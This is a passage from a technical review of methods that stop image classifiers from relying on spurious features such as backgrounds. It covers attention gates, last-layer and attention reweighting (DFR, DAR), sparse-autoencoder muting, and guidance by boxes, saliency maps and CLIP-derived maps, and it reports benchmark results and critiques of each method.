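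Another 10,000 images that showed none of the 431 car models served as examples of what to ignore. A penalty pushed down the highest score in each of these images and pushed up the highest score in each group of car images. This raised accuracy to 78.44%. Such labels take little work because nobody has to mark locations in the images, but they can only teach the gate to ignore the kinds of background those images contain. Without grouping, the penalty lowered accuracy from 73.64% to 70.77%, probably because it required a high-scoring region in every image, including those that didn't show the right car.

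For segmentation, a cheap alternative to a full outline is a scribble, a rough line drawn through each object. Valvano, Leo and Tsaftaris (2020), in *Learning to Segment from Scribbles using Multi-scale Adversarial Attention Gates*, built gates that can learn from such lines. They put a gate at each resolution in the second half of a U-Net, where it works in four steps:

1. A small classifier estimates, for every location, the probability of each class, such as a part of the heart, and of the background.
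2. The gate drops the background and adds up the other probabilities. The sum is the location's weight.
3. The network multiplies the feature map by these weights.
4. It enlarges the result and passes it to the next resolution.

Each weight here estimates the probability that the location belongs to an object, so a label for a location is also a label for the gate. The weights in Attention U-Net have no fixed meaning.

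Scribbles cover few locations, and Valvano and colleagues compute the classification loss only there, which trains the segmentation network to place each structure correctly. To train it on shape, they add a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell real outlines from predicted ones. The real outlines come from other images and needn't match the training images. The segmentation network has to produce outlines that pass as real at every resolution, which discourages stray patches labeled "heart" elsewhere in the scan.

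Valvano and colleagues report that, on heart scans, abdominal scans and photographs of people, their method matches models trained on full outlines. The method still needs expert outlines from some source, and only the scribbles penalize a plausible shape in the wrong place, because the discriminator would accept it.

### How many examples attention needs

Theory can say something about the number of examples, though only for simplified models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Shallow Vision Transformers*, analyse one attention layer followed by a small two-layer network. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

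- Every token is a slightly noisy copy of one of a fixed set of patterns. Two patterns decide between the two classes by majority vote, and the others have no effect on the label.
- The two classes are about equally common.
- The tokens that support the correct class outnumber those that support the wrong one by a sufficient margin.
- The starting model already separates the patterns fairly well, as a pre-trained model might, and the small network is wide enough.

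Let α be the average share of tokens that support the correct class. Training then reaches zero test error, with a probability of at least 0.99, if the number of examples N is at least of the order of

1/(α − ε)²

where ε collects the errors of the starting model, the noise in the tokens and a small term from training. If ε is negligible, halving the share of relevant tokens quadruples the number of examples. When the attention stays fixed at its starting values and only the rest of the model learns, the corresponding bound grows with 1/α⁴, so halving the share multiplies it by sixteen. Both bounds give a number that is enough, and fewer examples might do. On synthetic data, however, Li and colleagues found that the number needed did grow at about these rates.

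The theorem doesn't specifically cover irrelevant tokens that correlate with the label, as a spurious background does, but Li and colleagues tested that case by experiment. They trained a deeper model to separate birds from aeroplanes, with 90% of the birds but only 10% of the aeroplanes on a background of plants. On test images without this correlation, accuracy rose as they removed more of the background tokens. They knew which tokens were background, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether attention would have found them.

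Barnfield and colleagues study how faint a signal can be and still be classified when only a few of L tokens carry it. A classifier that averages all tokens needs a signal strength of the order of √L to classify very long inputs perfectly. Softmax attention with the best possible parameters needs only a little more than √(2 log L). For 10,000 tokens, these expressions are 100 and about 4.3. A gate that passes each score through a fixed sigmoid-like function also needs a strength of the order of √L, because the small weights it gives to thousands of irrelevant tokens add up. The proof assumes that the function doesn't change with input length, so a sigmoid whose offset increases with length might do better. Unlike softmax, a sigmoid gate can give near-zero weight to every part of an image that contains nothing relevant, but it may be worse at finding one faint signal in a long text.

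Barnfield and colleagues also show that attention can learn the wrong direction. The first updates may turn the attention away from the tokens that carry the signal, depending on how common positive examples are, how strong the signal is and how fast each part of the model learns. When this happens, more data aligns the attention more closely with the wrong direction.

Wrong labels are a separate problem from noisy tokens. Sakamoto and Sato (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, study them in a model where only the attention learns and a pre-trained classifier stays fixed. Each input has one token with a strong signal for its true class and one confusing token with a weak signal for the other. The result depends on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of the tokens and the number of examples n:

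- If SNR² is well above 1/n, the attention fits the correctly labelled examples and ignores the others.
- If SNR² is well below 1/n, it also fits the wrong labels by shifting its weight to the confusing token in those examples. It still classifies new inputs correctly, but only after far longer training.
- If the signal is weaker still, the attention picks tokens by their noise and does badly on new inputs.

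For attention to ignore wrong labels, the number of training examples, n, has to be well above 1/SNR², where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. The theorem applies only when the share of wrong labels is small, and it gives no formula for how many more examples are needed as that share grows.

Sakamoto and Sato also reset and retrained the weights of the last attention layer in pre-trained image and language models, with 10% of the labels wrong. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 20 training examples gave 95.9% accuracy and 1,000 gave 95.1%. On a set of news articles, accuracy fell from 83.6% with 20 examples to 77.6% with 1,000, apparently because the model had fitted more of the wrong labels. Most of the accuracy clearly came from pre-training, not from retraining the attention layer. None of these tests involved a known spurious feature.

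### Why a small gate overfits less

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that making a network much larger than it needs to be can raise its error on small groups even as its average error falls. They attribute this to the network relying on the spurious feature for most images and memorising the few exceptions individually. In very large networks, giving the exceptions more weight in training did not solve this, but removing images from the larger groups did. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the memorising to a small set of neurons that matter a great deal for training images from small groups and very little for the rest.

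Memorising also weakens the signal that would close a gate. In the bird example, suppose the rest of the network has memorised one disagreeing image and adds 6 to that image's pooled output. The prediction is now right, and the image's push on the background's score drops from 0.73 to 0.007. A single agreeing image pushes about nine times as hard in the opposite direction.

If the rest of the network is frozen, this can't happen, and the gate itself has limited capacity to memorise. One reason is that it can be very small. The gate of Zhuang and colleagues needs only 513 numbers for the network they used, one per feature map and a constant. Softmax pooling also limits the gate's output to a weighted average, which always lies between the lowest and highest values in the picture. In a mislabelled agreeing image, the bird and the background both count against the label, at −1 and −3, so no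 choice of weights can make the output positive. The gate could fit the error only if some location happened to support the wrong class, like the confusing token in Sakamoto and Sato's model. These limits may help explain how Chew and Wang can retrain attention on a small balanced set, and how Obidov and colleagues can train on as few as 30 prompts.

The same limits prevent a gate from correcting some mistakes. Suppose the frozen network wrongly scores a duck as −0.5 towards "waterbird" and the forest around it as −3. Closing the gate on the forest completely still leaves the output at −0.5. Correcting the mistake would require changing how the network itself scores the duck.

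A very small gate is also limited in what it can recognise. A gate that only adds up evidence from the feature maps cannot make the importance of darkness depend on size, as the tanh-and-sigmoid gate of Ilse and colleagues did with the cell nuclei. But for 512 features and 128 hidden units, their gate has 131,200 parameters, about 250 times as many as the simpler one, so it can more easily overfit a small training set.

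## Retraining only the attention on a small balanced image set

Retraining a small part of a network can help only if the rest of it already recognises the core feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that classifiers often recognise it even when their predictions follow the background. They fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds images with the usual 95% correlation between bird type and background. It reached 73.8% accuracy on the worst group of the ordinary test images and 93.7% on the same birds against plain grey. Another network, trained without any waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, scored 38.4% and 94% on the same two tests. Both networks could tell the birds apart, but the background often outweighed that evidence in the final prediction.

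### Deep Feature Reweighting

The last layer of an image classifier scores each class with a weighted sum of the network's final features. Kirichenko and colleagues reasoned that new weights might be enough to correct the predictions. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), trains the network as usual on the skewed data, then replaces the last layer with a new one fitted on a balanced set, keeping the earlier layers unchanged.

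The balanced set contains every held-out image from the smallest group and the same number, drawn at random, from each of the others. Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the draw ten times and average the resulting weights. A penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which helps because the set is small compared with the number of features. Using training images instead of held-out ones gave clearly worse results, which fits the memorising described above.

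DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Group DRO, which needs a group label for every training image, reached 91.4% and 88.9%. The gains were smaller on text, from 65.9% to 74.7% for the sentence pairs with misleading negation words and from 55.6% to 70.1% for toxic comments. Average accuracy on Waterbirds, weighted by each group's share of the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, presumably because the background had helped the model classify the common images.

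Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined whether models still rely on spurious features after DFR. In their skin-cancer training set, nearly half of the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. DFR raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8% and set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero. But some of the features that kept a large weight responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. This suggests that a retrained last layer can do much better on the worst group while still responding to the spurious feature, though the evidence is a few example heat maps, and Le and colleagues warn that such maps may be inaccurate.

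### How averaging mixes the bird with the water

Chew and Wang attribute the problem to global average pooling, which averages each feature map equally over all locations just before the last layer. The last layer then receives one number per feature map, with no information about where in the image the response occurred.

Suppose each picture has two locations, one showing the bird and one the background, and a feature map has the value 2 at a waterbird's plumage, 4 at water and 0 elsewhere. A duck in a forest then averages (2 + 0)/2 = 1, and a sparrow on a lake averages (0 + 4)/2 = 2. If the network puts any positive weight on this feature, it scores the sparrow as more of a waterbird than the duck. A weight of zero discards the plumage along with the water. If the network takes a weighted average with 90% of the weight on the bird's location, the duck gets 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the sparrow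 gets 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.

A last layer can correct for mixed features only by subtraction. If another map responded to water alone, the layer could give that map a negative weight and cancel the water's contribution. Mixed features therefore don't guarantee that DFR will fail, and how far it falls short depends on the features the network has learned.

Chew and Wang used Dominoes, a dataset of composite images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a small photograph in the bottom half. Each image is labeled by the object in the photograph, which belongs to one of ten classes. Each class is paired with one digit, and about 95% of the training images follow this pairing, which makes the digit a spurious feature. The two halves are easy to swap between images, so researchers can measure the effect of each.

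### Core Effect Percentage

Chew and Wang's measure, Core Effect Percentage (CEP), compares two changes to the same image. They replace the core half with the core half of another image, leave the digit alone, and add up the absolute changes in the model's outputs. This sum is E_core. Replacing the digit and leaving the photograph alone gives E_spu. Then

CEP = average over images of E_core / (E_core + E_spu) × 100%

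For example, suppose that a model with three classes gives an image of an aeroplane these outputs:

| Image | Aeroplane | Car | Ship | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – |
| Photograph replaced by a ship | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Digit replaced by the one that goes with cars | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

For this image the result is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. The score would be 100% for a model that ignored the digit and 0% for one that ignored the photograph. Because CEP is a ratio, it doesn't measure how large either effect is. Changes of 0.08 and 0.04 would also give 67%.

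Chew and Wang also applied the measure to the network's 512 final feature maps. After ordinary training, a typical map scored around 50% overall, so it responded about equally to the digit and the photograph. But single locations within a map often scored close to 0% or 100%. The two kinds of evidence were still largely separate in space until the averaging combined them.

### Deep Attention Reweighting

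Chew and Wang's alternative, Deep Attention Reweighting (DAR), replaces the average with an attention module. The training has three steps:

1. They train the whole network in the ordinary way on the skewed data.
2. They remove the global average and put the attention module in its place.
3. They freeze the convolutional layers and train only the attention module and the last layer on the balanced set.

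An image has no token to supply the query, so DAR uses several query vectors learned in training. The keys and values come from the feature maps, with one vector for each location.

The module has two attention layers. In the first, each query is updated with information from the picture. In the second, the updated queries set the weights the module uses to gather the final content. Each layer has several heads, which can focus on different parts of the picture. The module averages the results for all the queries into a single vector, the same size as the old average, and passes it to the network's last layer.

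Chew and Wang left out positional encodings, which attention models usually use to represent where each part of the input lies. The photograph in Dominoes is always in the bottom half, so with these encodings the module could have learned to ignore the top half of every image. Without them, DAR has to find the photograph mainly by its content, as it would need to do for a bird that can appear anywhere in an image.

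By Chew and Wang's formulas, two DAR layers for 512 feature maps contain about 2.1 million weights if the layers don't share any, compared with 513 in the car-model gate described above. DAR also passes the content through learned matrices, so its output isn't limited to a weighted average of the original features. The safeguards of a very small gate against overfitting therefore apply to DAR only in part, although the frozen convolutional layers still can't memorise the balanced images.

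The balanced set has 1,000 images for each dataset, equal to 2.3% of the training set size for Dominoes (43,960 images) and 14% for the smallest dataset (6,992). Dominoes has 100 combinations of object and digit, so its balanced set has about ten images of each. Chew and Wang use another 1,000 images to choose the training settings and when to stop, based on accuracy where the spurious correlation fails. Those images also need labels for the spurious feature, so the method requires more labelling than the size of the balanced set suggests.

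### The labels decide what the module suppresses

Chew and Wang compared DAR with DFR on Dominoes, along with two versions of DFR that retrain more of the network.

| Training | CEP of the prediction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on data without the spurious correlation | 95.6% |
| Ordinary training on the skewed data | 69.9% |
| DFR | 81.6% |
| DFR with an extra layer before the output | 83.0% |
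| DFR that also retrains the final convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| DAR | 95.2% |
| DAR trained to predict the digit | 6.1% |

DAR comes within half a point of a network trained on data where the digit didn't help predict the label. This is direct evidence of suppression, but Chew and Wang report CEP only for Dominoes, where a straight line separates the digit from the rest of the image.

For the last row of the table, Chew and Wang trained the same kind of module to predict the digit instead, and it suppressed the photograph almost as thoroughly as DAR had suppressed the digit. The module's design doesn't favour objects over digits. The features it keeps depend on which ones predict the labels in the balanced set, for the reasons given in the section on learning from few labels. If that set contained another spurious feature that nobody had noticed and balanced, nothing in the training would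 lead DAR to suppress it.

The table includes versions of DFR that retrain extra layers, to check whether DAR wins only because it has more trainable parameters. According to Chew and Wang, retraining the final convolutional layer gives DFR substantially more trainable parameters than DAR, yet its CEP is still almost ten points lower. They repeated the comparison on Spuco-Animals, a dataset of birds and dogs, using accuracy as the measure. The larger version of DFR again improved only modestly and stayed behind DAR. Each simplification of DAR's attention module, such as using a single query or a single layer, also lowered accuracy on this dataset.

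### Accuracy on six datasets

For the main comparison, Chew and Wang report minority-group accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. Minority-group accuracy is the average accuracy over all test images in which the spurious correlation fails. In the table, subsampling means ordinary training on a random subset with groups of equal size. Methods that do not use a separate balanced set received its 1,000 images as extra training data.

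| Dataset | Class / spurious feature | Ordinary | Subsampling | Group DRO | DFR | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | object / digit | 67.5 | 72.9 | 78.9 | 75.6 | 79.0 |
| Spawrious | dog breed / scenery | 89.2 | 98.8 | 95.0 | 94.6 | 98.6 |
| Waterbirds | bird type / background | 67.4 | 75.1 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 74.6 |
| Spuco-Animals | animal type / background | 39.8 | 59.2 | 65.3 | 63.2 | 67.1 |
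| CelebA | hair colour / gender | 90.8 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| UrbanCars | car type / background and nearby objects | 73.0 | 81.6 | 82.2 | 87.1 | 89.7 |

DAR beats DFR on all six datasets, by 1.2 to 4.0 points. The results are averages over three random seeds, though, and the 1.2-point gain on CelebA is smaller than the standard deviation of DFR's result (1.3). The gains on Dominoes, Spawrious and Spuco-Animals are more reliable.

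DAR's results are more mixed against methods that use group labels for the whole training set. On Waterbirds, group DRO beats DAR by two points and subsampling beats it by half a point. Subsampling and DAR are effectively tied on Spawrious, as are group DRO and DAR on Dominoes. DAR's main advantage over these methods is that it needs far fewer labels for the spurious feature.

The Waterbirds figures can't be compared directly with the higher 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported for DFR. Chew and Wang used a smaller network, ResNet-18, and started it from random weights so that knowledge from pre-training would not affect the comparison. They also split the data differently and used the other accuracy measure. In further tests with a larger network, with pre-trained weights and with a weaker correlation of 90%, they report that DAR still outperformed DFR.

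On Dominoes, DAR still misclassifies 21% of the images in which the digit is misleading, although the digit now has almost no effect on its predictions. Most of those errors must come from the network's difficulty in recognising small photographs, which reweighting locations cannot fix. Chew and Wang found that both DFR and DAR improved when they first trained the network with a method designed to learn better features. Accuracy alone would not have distinguished errors caused by the digit from errors in recognising the photographs, a limitation discussed in the section on testing suppression.

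### When colour and shape share every location

An attention weight multiplies everything at its location. If the content at location i is the sum of a shape signal and a colour signal, the pooled output is

z = Σ a_i (shape_i + colour_i) = Σ a_i shape_i + Σ a_i colour_i

and lowering a_i weakens both signals together. Attention can separate them only if some locations carry more of one than of the other.

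Chew and Wang tested the extreme case with Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the ink colour correlates with the class. Every stroke that shows the shape also shows the colour. DAR did about as well as DFR there, so the attention module made little difference. CelebA is an intermediate case because hair colour and the facial features that indicate gender partly overlap, and the gain on it was the smallest of the six.

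### Muting units in a sparse autoencoder

One possible way around such overlap is to separate features by what they represent instead of by location. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a list of features using a larger number of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each unit then represents one thing, such as a patch on the skin, even if the original features mix several.

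They train the autoencoder on the outputs of the classifier's second-to-last layer, which needs no labels for the spurious feature. They then use a small set of images with such labels to calculate how strongly each unit's activity correlates with the feature. They set the 1% of units with the highest correlations to zero, convert the rest back into ordinary features and pass these to the original last layer, leaving the classifier unchanged.

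The table gives worst-group accuracy with 25 or 200 labelled images from each of four groups.

| Dataset and network | Unmodified | DFR, 25 | Muting, 25 | DFR, 200 | Muting, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, ResNet-50 | 33.5 | 20.6 | 74.9 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6 | 47.0 | 52.8 | 66.1 | 58.9 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9 | 78.4 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 83.6 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2 | 58.4 | 41.2 | 57.0 | 50.3 |

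With ResNet-50 and few labels, muting is clearly better than DFR. On the skin images, 25 examples per group were so few that DFR did worse than the unmodified network. Muting reached 74.3% on the skin lesions and 81.8% on Waterbirds with only 50 labelled images, all from one class. One class is enough because muting uses the labels only to find units that follow the spurious feature, and does not train a new classifier to tell the classes apart.

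The advantage depends on the network. With AlexNet, an older and simpler design, muting does worse than DFR on Waterbirds at every number of labels, and on the skin images with 100 or more labels per group. Ahsan and colleagues observe that the number of labels hardly affects results when specific units clearly encode the shortcut, as with ResNet-50 on the skin images. If there are no such units, more labels can't help much. They didn't compare their method with DAR or test it on coloured digits, so its advantage over attention in that case is possible but untested.

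### Alignment-Gated Suppression

Dwivedi, Kalagond and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Internal Alignment Flows for Robust Learning Under Spurious Correlations*, train without any labels for the spurious feature. Their method, Alignment-Gated Suppression, assumes that a shortcut will show up as an unusually strong contribution to confident predictions. For feature j and class k it calculates

e_jk = −p_k · W_jk · φ_j

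where φ_j is the value of the feature, W_jk is its weight in the last layer and p_k is the probability that the model gives to the class. A more negative score means stronger support. With a probability of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5, a feature with a value of 2 scores −0.90 and a feature with a value of 0.4 scores −0.18.

During training, the method keeps a running average of these scores over images of each class. After five passes through the data, it begins to shrink the weights of the 20% of features with the most negative averages. In the Waterbirds experiments, each step multiplied those weights by about 0.92 and all the others by 0.996. Ten such steps would more than halve a weight in the first group if ordinary training did not push it back up. This gate acts on the connections between features and classes, regardless of where in the image a feature occurs.

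On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 80.9%. Just Train Twice reached 85.0% in the same table. DFR, which does use a balanced set, reached 92.9% with the same type of pre-trained network, though from a higher starting point. On a version of CelebA in which gender is the class and hair colour is the spurious feature, accuracy on the images that break the correlation rose from 52.5% to 94.0%, the best result in the comparison.

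The method still uses some group labels, because Dwivedi and colleagues generally choose the final model by its worst-group accuracy on validation images. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) also uses group labels to choose the model, but reports that retraining the last layer can otherwise work well without them.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that the strongest support for a prediction comes from the shortcut. If a network relies mostly on the bird, the method will shrink the bird's weights, as Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledge. In their graphs, spurious features have more negative scores than robust ones, but they define a feature as spurious by how often the gate shrinks it. Since the gate shrinks the features with the most negative scores, the graphs would look much the same whichever features were really spurious.

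Another of their experiments comes closer to testing suppression. It uses photographs of objects pasted onto new backgrounds, which come either from another image of the same class or from an image of a random class. The method raised accuracy from 91.1% to 94.3% on matching backgrounds and from 80.2% to 82.5% on random ones. The gap between the two, which measures how much a matching background helps, grew from 10.9 to 11.8 points, so the network had not become less dependent on the background.

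## Showing the model where to look with marked regions and words

Retraining on a balanced set requires images that break the spurious correlation. If every waterbird in the training data is on water, the water predicts the label as well as the bird does. A person can remove the ambiguity by drawing a box around the bird or, in a text, by underlining the words that justify the label. Researchers use these marks in training by adding a penalty.

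### A penalty on attention outside the mark

For softmax attention weights a_i, the simplest penalty is the total weight outside the marked region:

L = L_class + λ · (sum of a_i over all locations outside the mark)

L_class is the ordinary classification loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the bird example from the section on few labels, the bird and the background both start with a weight of 0.5, and the gate opens completely to the background if the background matches the label in every training image. A box around the bird adds a term to the gradient for the background's score. This term is λ × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25λ, from the derivative of softmax, compared with −0.060 from the classification loss. At λ = 1 the gate therefore starts to close to the background, even though the background still helps the model predict the label.

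The next table continues the training until the two pushes cancel out.

| λ | Final weight on the background | Prediction on disagreeing images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | approaches 1 | wrong |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | wrong |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | wrong |
| 0.4 | 0.19 | right |
| 0.6 | approaches 0 | right |

If only 1% of the images have boxes and the gate gives every background the same score, the penalty's average gradient is a hundred times smaller than if every image had boxes, so λ must be a hundred times larger to get the same result. A few boxes can then control the gate for all images, as long as the unmarked backgrounds resemble the marked ones.

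### Supervising a gate or a saliency map

In this example, the attention weight multiplies the content, so lowering the weight reduces what reaches the classifier. Much of the image research on "attention guidance" instead supervises a saliency map, which shows how much each pixel mattered to the prediction by some measure. The map is calculated after the network has made its prediction, and the network doesn't multiply anything by it.

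Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced the best-known version in 2017 under the name Right for the Right Reasons (RRR). It measures a pixel's importance by the gradient, the rate at which the output f changes when the pixel x_i changes slightly:

L = L_class + λ · Σ (m_i · ∂f/∂x_i)² + β · (sum of the squared network weights)

Here m_i is 1 for a pixel marked as irrelevant and 0 for a relevant one. The last term is ordinary weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small. Training adjusts the whole network until small changes to the irrelevant pixels hardly affect the output.

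A gradient accounts for every path from the pixel to the output, while an attention weight accounts only for what passes through its gate. But the gradient measures only the effect of small changes, so a network can keep the penalty low and still use the background. Suppose the background enters the output as tanh(3b), where b is +1 for water and −1 for land. At b = 1 the slope is only 0.03, so the penalty is close to zero, yet replacing the water with land moves the output from +0.995 to −0.995.

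### Boxes on 1% of the training images

*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest test of how few marked images are enough. It uses Waterbirds-100, a version of Waterbirds in which the type of bird matches the background in every training image. The researchers gave the model boxes for a random 1% of the images, which would be about 48 in a training set of the usual size.

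Their networks, called B-cos networks, multiply each input by a set of weights that depends on the input, so a map of these products gives each pixel's contribution to the class score. This makes the map more closely tied to the computation than a plain gradient is. Rao and colleagues compared two penalties. The L1 loss compares the map with the box pixel by pixel, so it rewards a map that fills the whole box, including any background in the corners. Their own Energy loss uses only the share of the positive contributions that falls inside the box:

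Energy loss = −(positive contributions inside the box) / (all positive contributions)

If the contributions inside the box add up to 3 and those outside it add up to 1, the loss is −0.75, no matter how the 3 is distributed.

They also reversed the task. The same images and labels now stood for land and water, and the region outside the box counted as relevant.

| Training | Bird task, worst group | Bird task, overall | Background task, worst group | Background task, overall |
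|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 43.4 | 68.7 | 56.6 | 80.1 |
| L1 loss | 51.1 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 82.2 |
| Energy loss | 56.1 | 71.2 | 62.8 | 83.6 |

The worst group in both tasks is waterbirds on land, where a wrong answer in the bird task is a right answer in the background task. Without boxes, the model classified 43.4% of these images by the bird. With the Energy loss, this share rose to 56.1% when the boxes marked the bird as relevant and fell to 37.2% when they marked the background. A penalty that only made training noisier would probably not move the share in opposite directions, so the location of the boxes must have mattered.

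The boxes only partly solved the problem, since the guided model still misclassified 44% of the waterbirds on land. On a set of everyday photographs, boxes on 25 images raised the share of the map inside the boxes by up to 23 points with almost no loss in classification score. However, this gain was measured on the same map that the training was designed to change.

### Maps from a text description

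In 2022, Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, had replaced hand-drawn marks with a description of the task. Their method, GALS, works in four steps:

1. It gives the phrases "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird" to CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with captions to match pictures with text.
2. A method called GradCAM uses gradients to find which locations in CLIP's last feature maps raise the match between picture and phrase. This produces a 7 × 7 map for each training image.
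3. GALS enlarges the map to the size of the image and takes one minus its value as the irrelevance of each pixel.
4. It trains a separate classifier with a penalty on input gradients, as in RRR, weighted by this irrelevance. The finished classifier no longer needs CLIP.

On ordinary Waterbirds, GALS raised worst-group accuracy by 2.9 points over the best alternative tested, which gave more weight to the rarer class. On Waterbirds-100, the gain over the best alternative was 15.2 points, so a description helped most where the class labels carried no information about which feature to use. As with the reversed boxes, phrases about landscapes instead improved a background classifier, raising its worst-group accuracy by 7.3 points.

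The method fails when CLIP finds the wrong region, and Petryk and colleagues acknowledge that it applies only when the bias and the relevant feature occupy different pixels. Its results also benefited somewhat from the validation set, in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. Choosing settings on such images favours a model that ignores the background, even if nobody labels the backgrounds.

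Petryk and colleagues also tried supervising a real attention map, in the Attention Branch Network. With the same CLIP maps, the network's average per-class accuracy on validation images was 86.1%, against 87.3% for the gradient penalty. This is weak evidence against supervising gates, because this network's gate can emphasise the bird but cannot suppress the water. The network multiplies its features by the attention map and adds the result to the original features, so a weight of 0 leaves the features at a location unchanged and a weight of 1 doubles them.

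### Yes-or-no labels

Judging a saliency map takes less work than drawing one. In *SLIM*, Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked people only whether a GradCAM map highlighted the right part of an image. They first trained an ordinary, biased model and grouped the images by the features it focused on. A person judged the most typical image in each group, and an algorithm extended the answers to similar images.

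SLIM uses these answers to select training data rather than in an attention loss. It discards images on which the model probably focused on the wrong region. For the rest, it uses the map to separate the features of the object from those of its surroundings, then picks a subset in which each kind of object appears in varied surroundings. To produce the final model, SLIM either trains on this subset in the ordinary way or retrains the last layer on a subset of the validation images.

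The labels covered 2.5% of the Waterbirds training set, or about 120 images. Xuan and colleagues report that SLIM's worst-group results matched or exceeded those of leading methods at the time. They overstate the saving in labels, though. Their comparison lists the Energy loss as needing a box on every training image, but Rao and colleagues had obtained their Waterbirds gains with boxes on 1% of the images. SLIM also relies on the biased model focusing on the right region in a varied enough set of images, which would be hard to achieve if the model focused on the background in almost all of them.

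### Penalising the steepest nearby gradient

Later work dealt with the weakness of the tanh example. Ghitu, Piratla and Wicker (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalise the largest gradient anywhere near the training image instead of the gradient at the image itself:

L = L_class + λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, over all changes ξ smaller than ε

The mask m restricts changes to the pixels marked as irrelevant. In the tanh example, allowing b to move by 0.5 gives a slope of 0.54, where the original penalty measured 0.03.

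Finding the exact maximum takes too much computation for a real network. Ghitu and colleagues approximate it by trying random changes, by searching step by step for a bad one, or by calculating an upper bound. Random trials and searches can miss the worst case, while the upper bound always covers it but becomes too loose for large networks. They call the method R4 and compare it with RRR and with IBP-Ex, an earlier method that limits how much the output itself can change when the irrelevant pixels do. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

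| Training | Digits with a grey patch | Skin lesions | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| RRR | 85.4 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| IBP-Ex with RRR | 88.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| R4, random changes | 88.9 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| R4, search | 89.5 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| R4, upper bound | 94.7 | 71.5 | 82.3 |

The upper bound gives a clear gain on the digits. Results on the photographs vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.2 points for the bound on skin lesions, so its lead there over the earlier method is weak evidence of an improvement. More direct evidence comes from a set of everyday photographs too large for the bound. The search version matched ordinary training there at 99.1% accuracy, while a score for the network's sensitivity to relevant pixels compared with irrelevant ones rose from 48.5 to 68.5.

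R4 also needs fewer masks than RRR. On the digits, as Ghitu and colleagues removed masks, the version of R4 with the bound kept its worst-group accuracy until none were left, whereas RRR quickly got worse. They attribute part of RRR's weakness to its dependence on strong weight decay, which also makes the network less sensitive to the relevant pixels.

The accuracy of the masks mattered more than their number. Enlarging the irrelevant region did the most damage because it covered part of the object, while shrinking it did little. Rao and colleagues had similarly found that enlarging their boxes around the object by up to 50% left the results of the Energy loss almost unchanged. Both findings suggest that annotators should draw the relevant region generously, since a box that cuts off part of the bird does more harm than one that includes some water.

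Removing one shortcut may also lead a model to rely more on another that nobody marked, as Ghitu and colleagues concede.

### When to start the alignment

A network that learns to classify and match a map at the same time may settle on the shortcut before the map has any effect. In *Learning to Look*, Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025) therefore first trained a small network only to match maps from a vision-language model, then introduced the class labels after 11 to 13 passes through the data. In a later thesis, *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification*, Yang (2026) instead recommends training the classifier first and then adding the alignment. Yang argues that strong early alignment can stop a network from learning to tell complex images apart, and reports that classifying first worked best on digits, Waterbirds and photographs of red meat, with better results than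 GALS on all three.

GALS penalises input gradients, whereas both of these studies align the network's class activation map. At each location, this map is the sum of the final features multiplied by the last layer's weights for the class. In a ResNet, the class score is the average of this map over all locations, plus a constant, so lowering the map over the water reduces that region's contribution to the score. However, the features at the bird's location may already contain information about the water, for the reasons given in the section on where a gate can sit.

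The 2025 experiments again show that marking a location doesn't stop a model from relying on a misleading feature inside it. RRR raised accuracy from 52.8% to 99.0% when a grey patch at the edge of the picture revealed the digit. But accuracy stayed at 0.1%, the same as with ordinary training, when the ink colour revealed the digit and the test images reversed the colours. A mask around the digit includes its colour, just as DAR's attention weights did. Yang and colleagues reached 64.9% by reducing each map to a thin band along the edge of the digit. The band still contains colour, so it is unclear why this helped so much.

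### Cutting out the object instead

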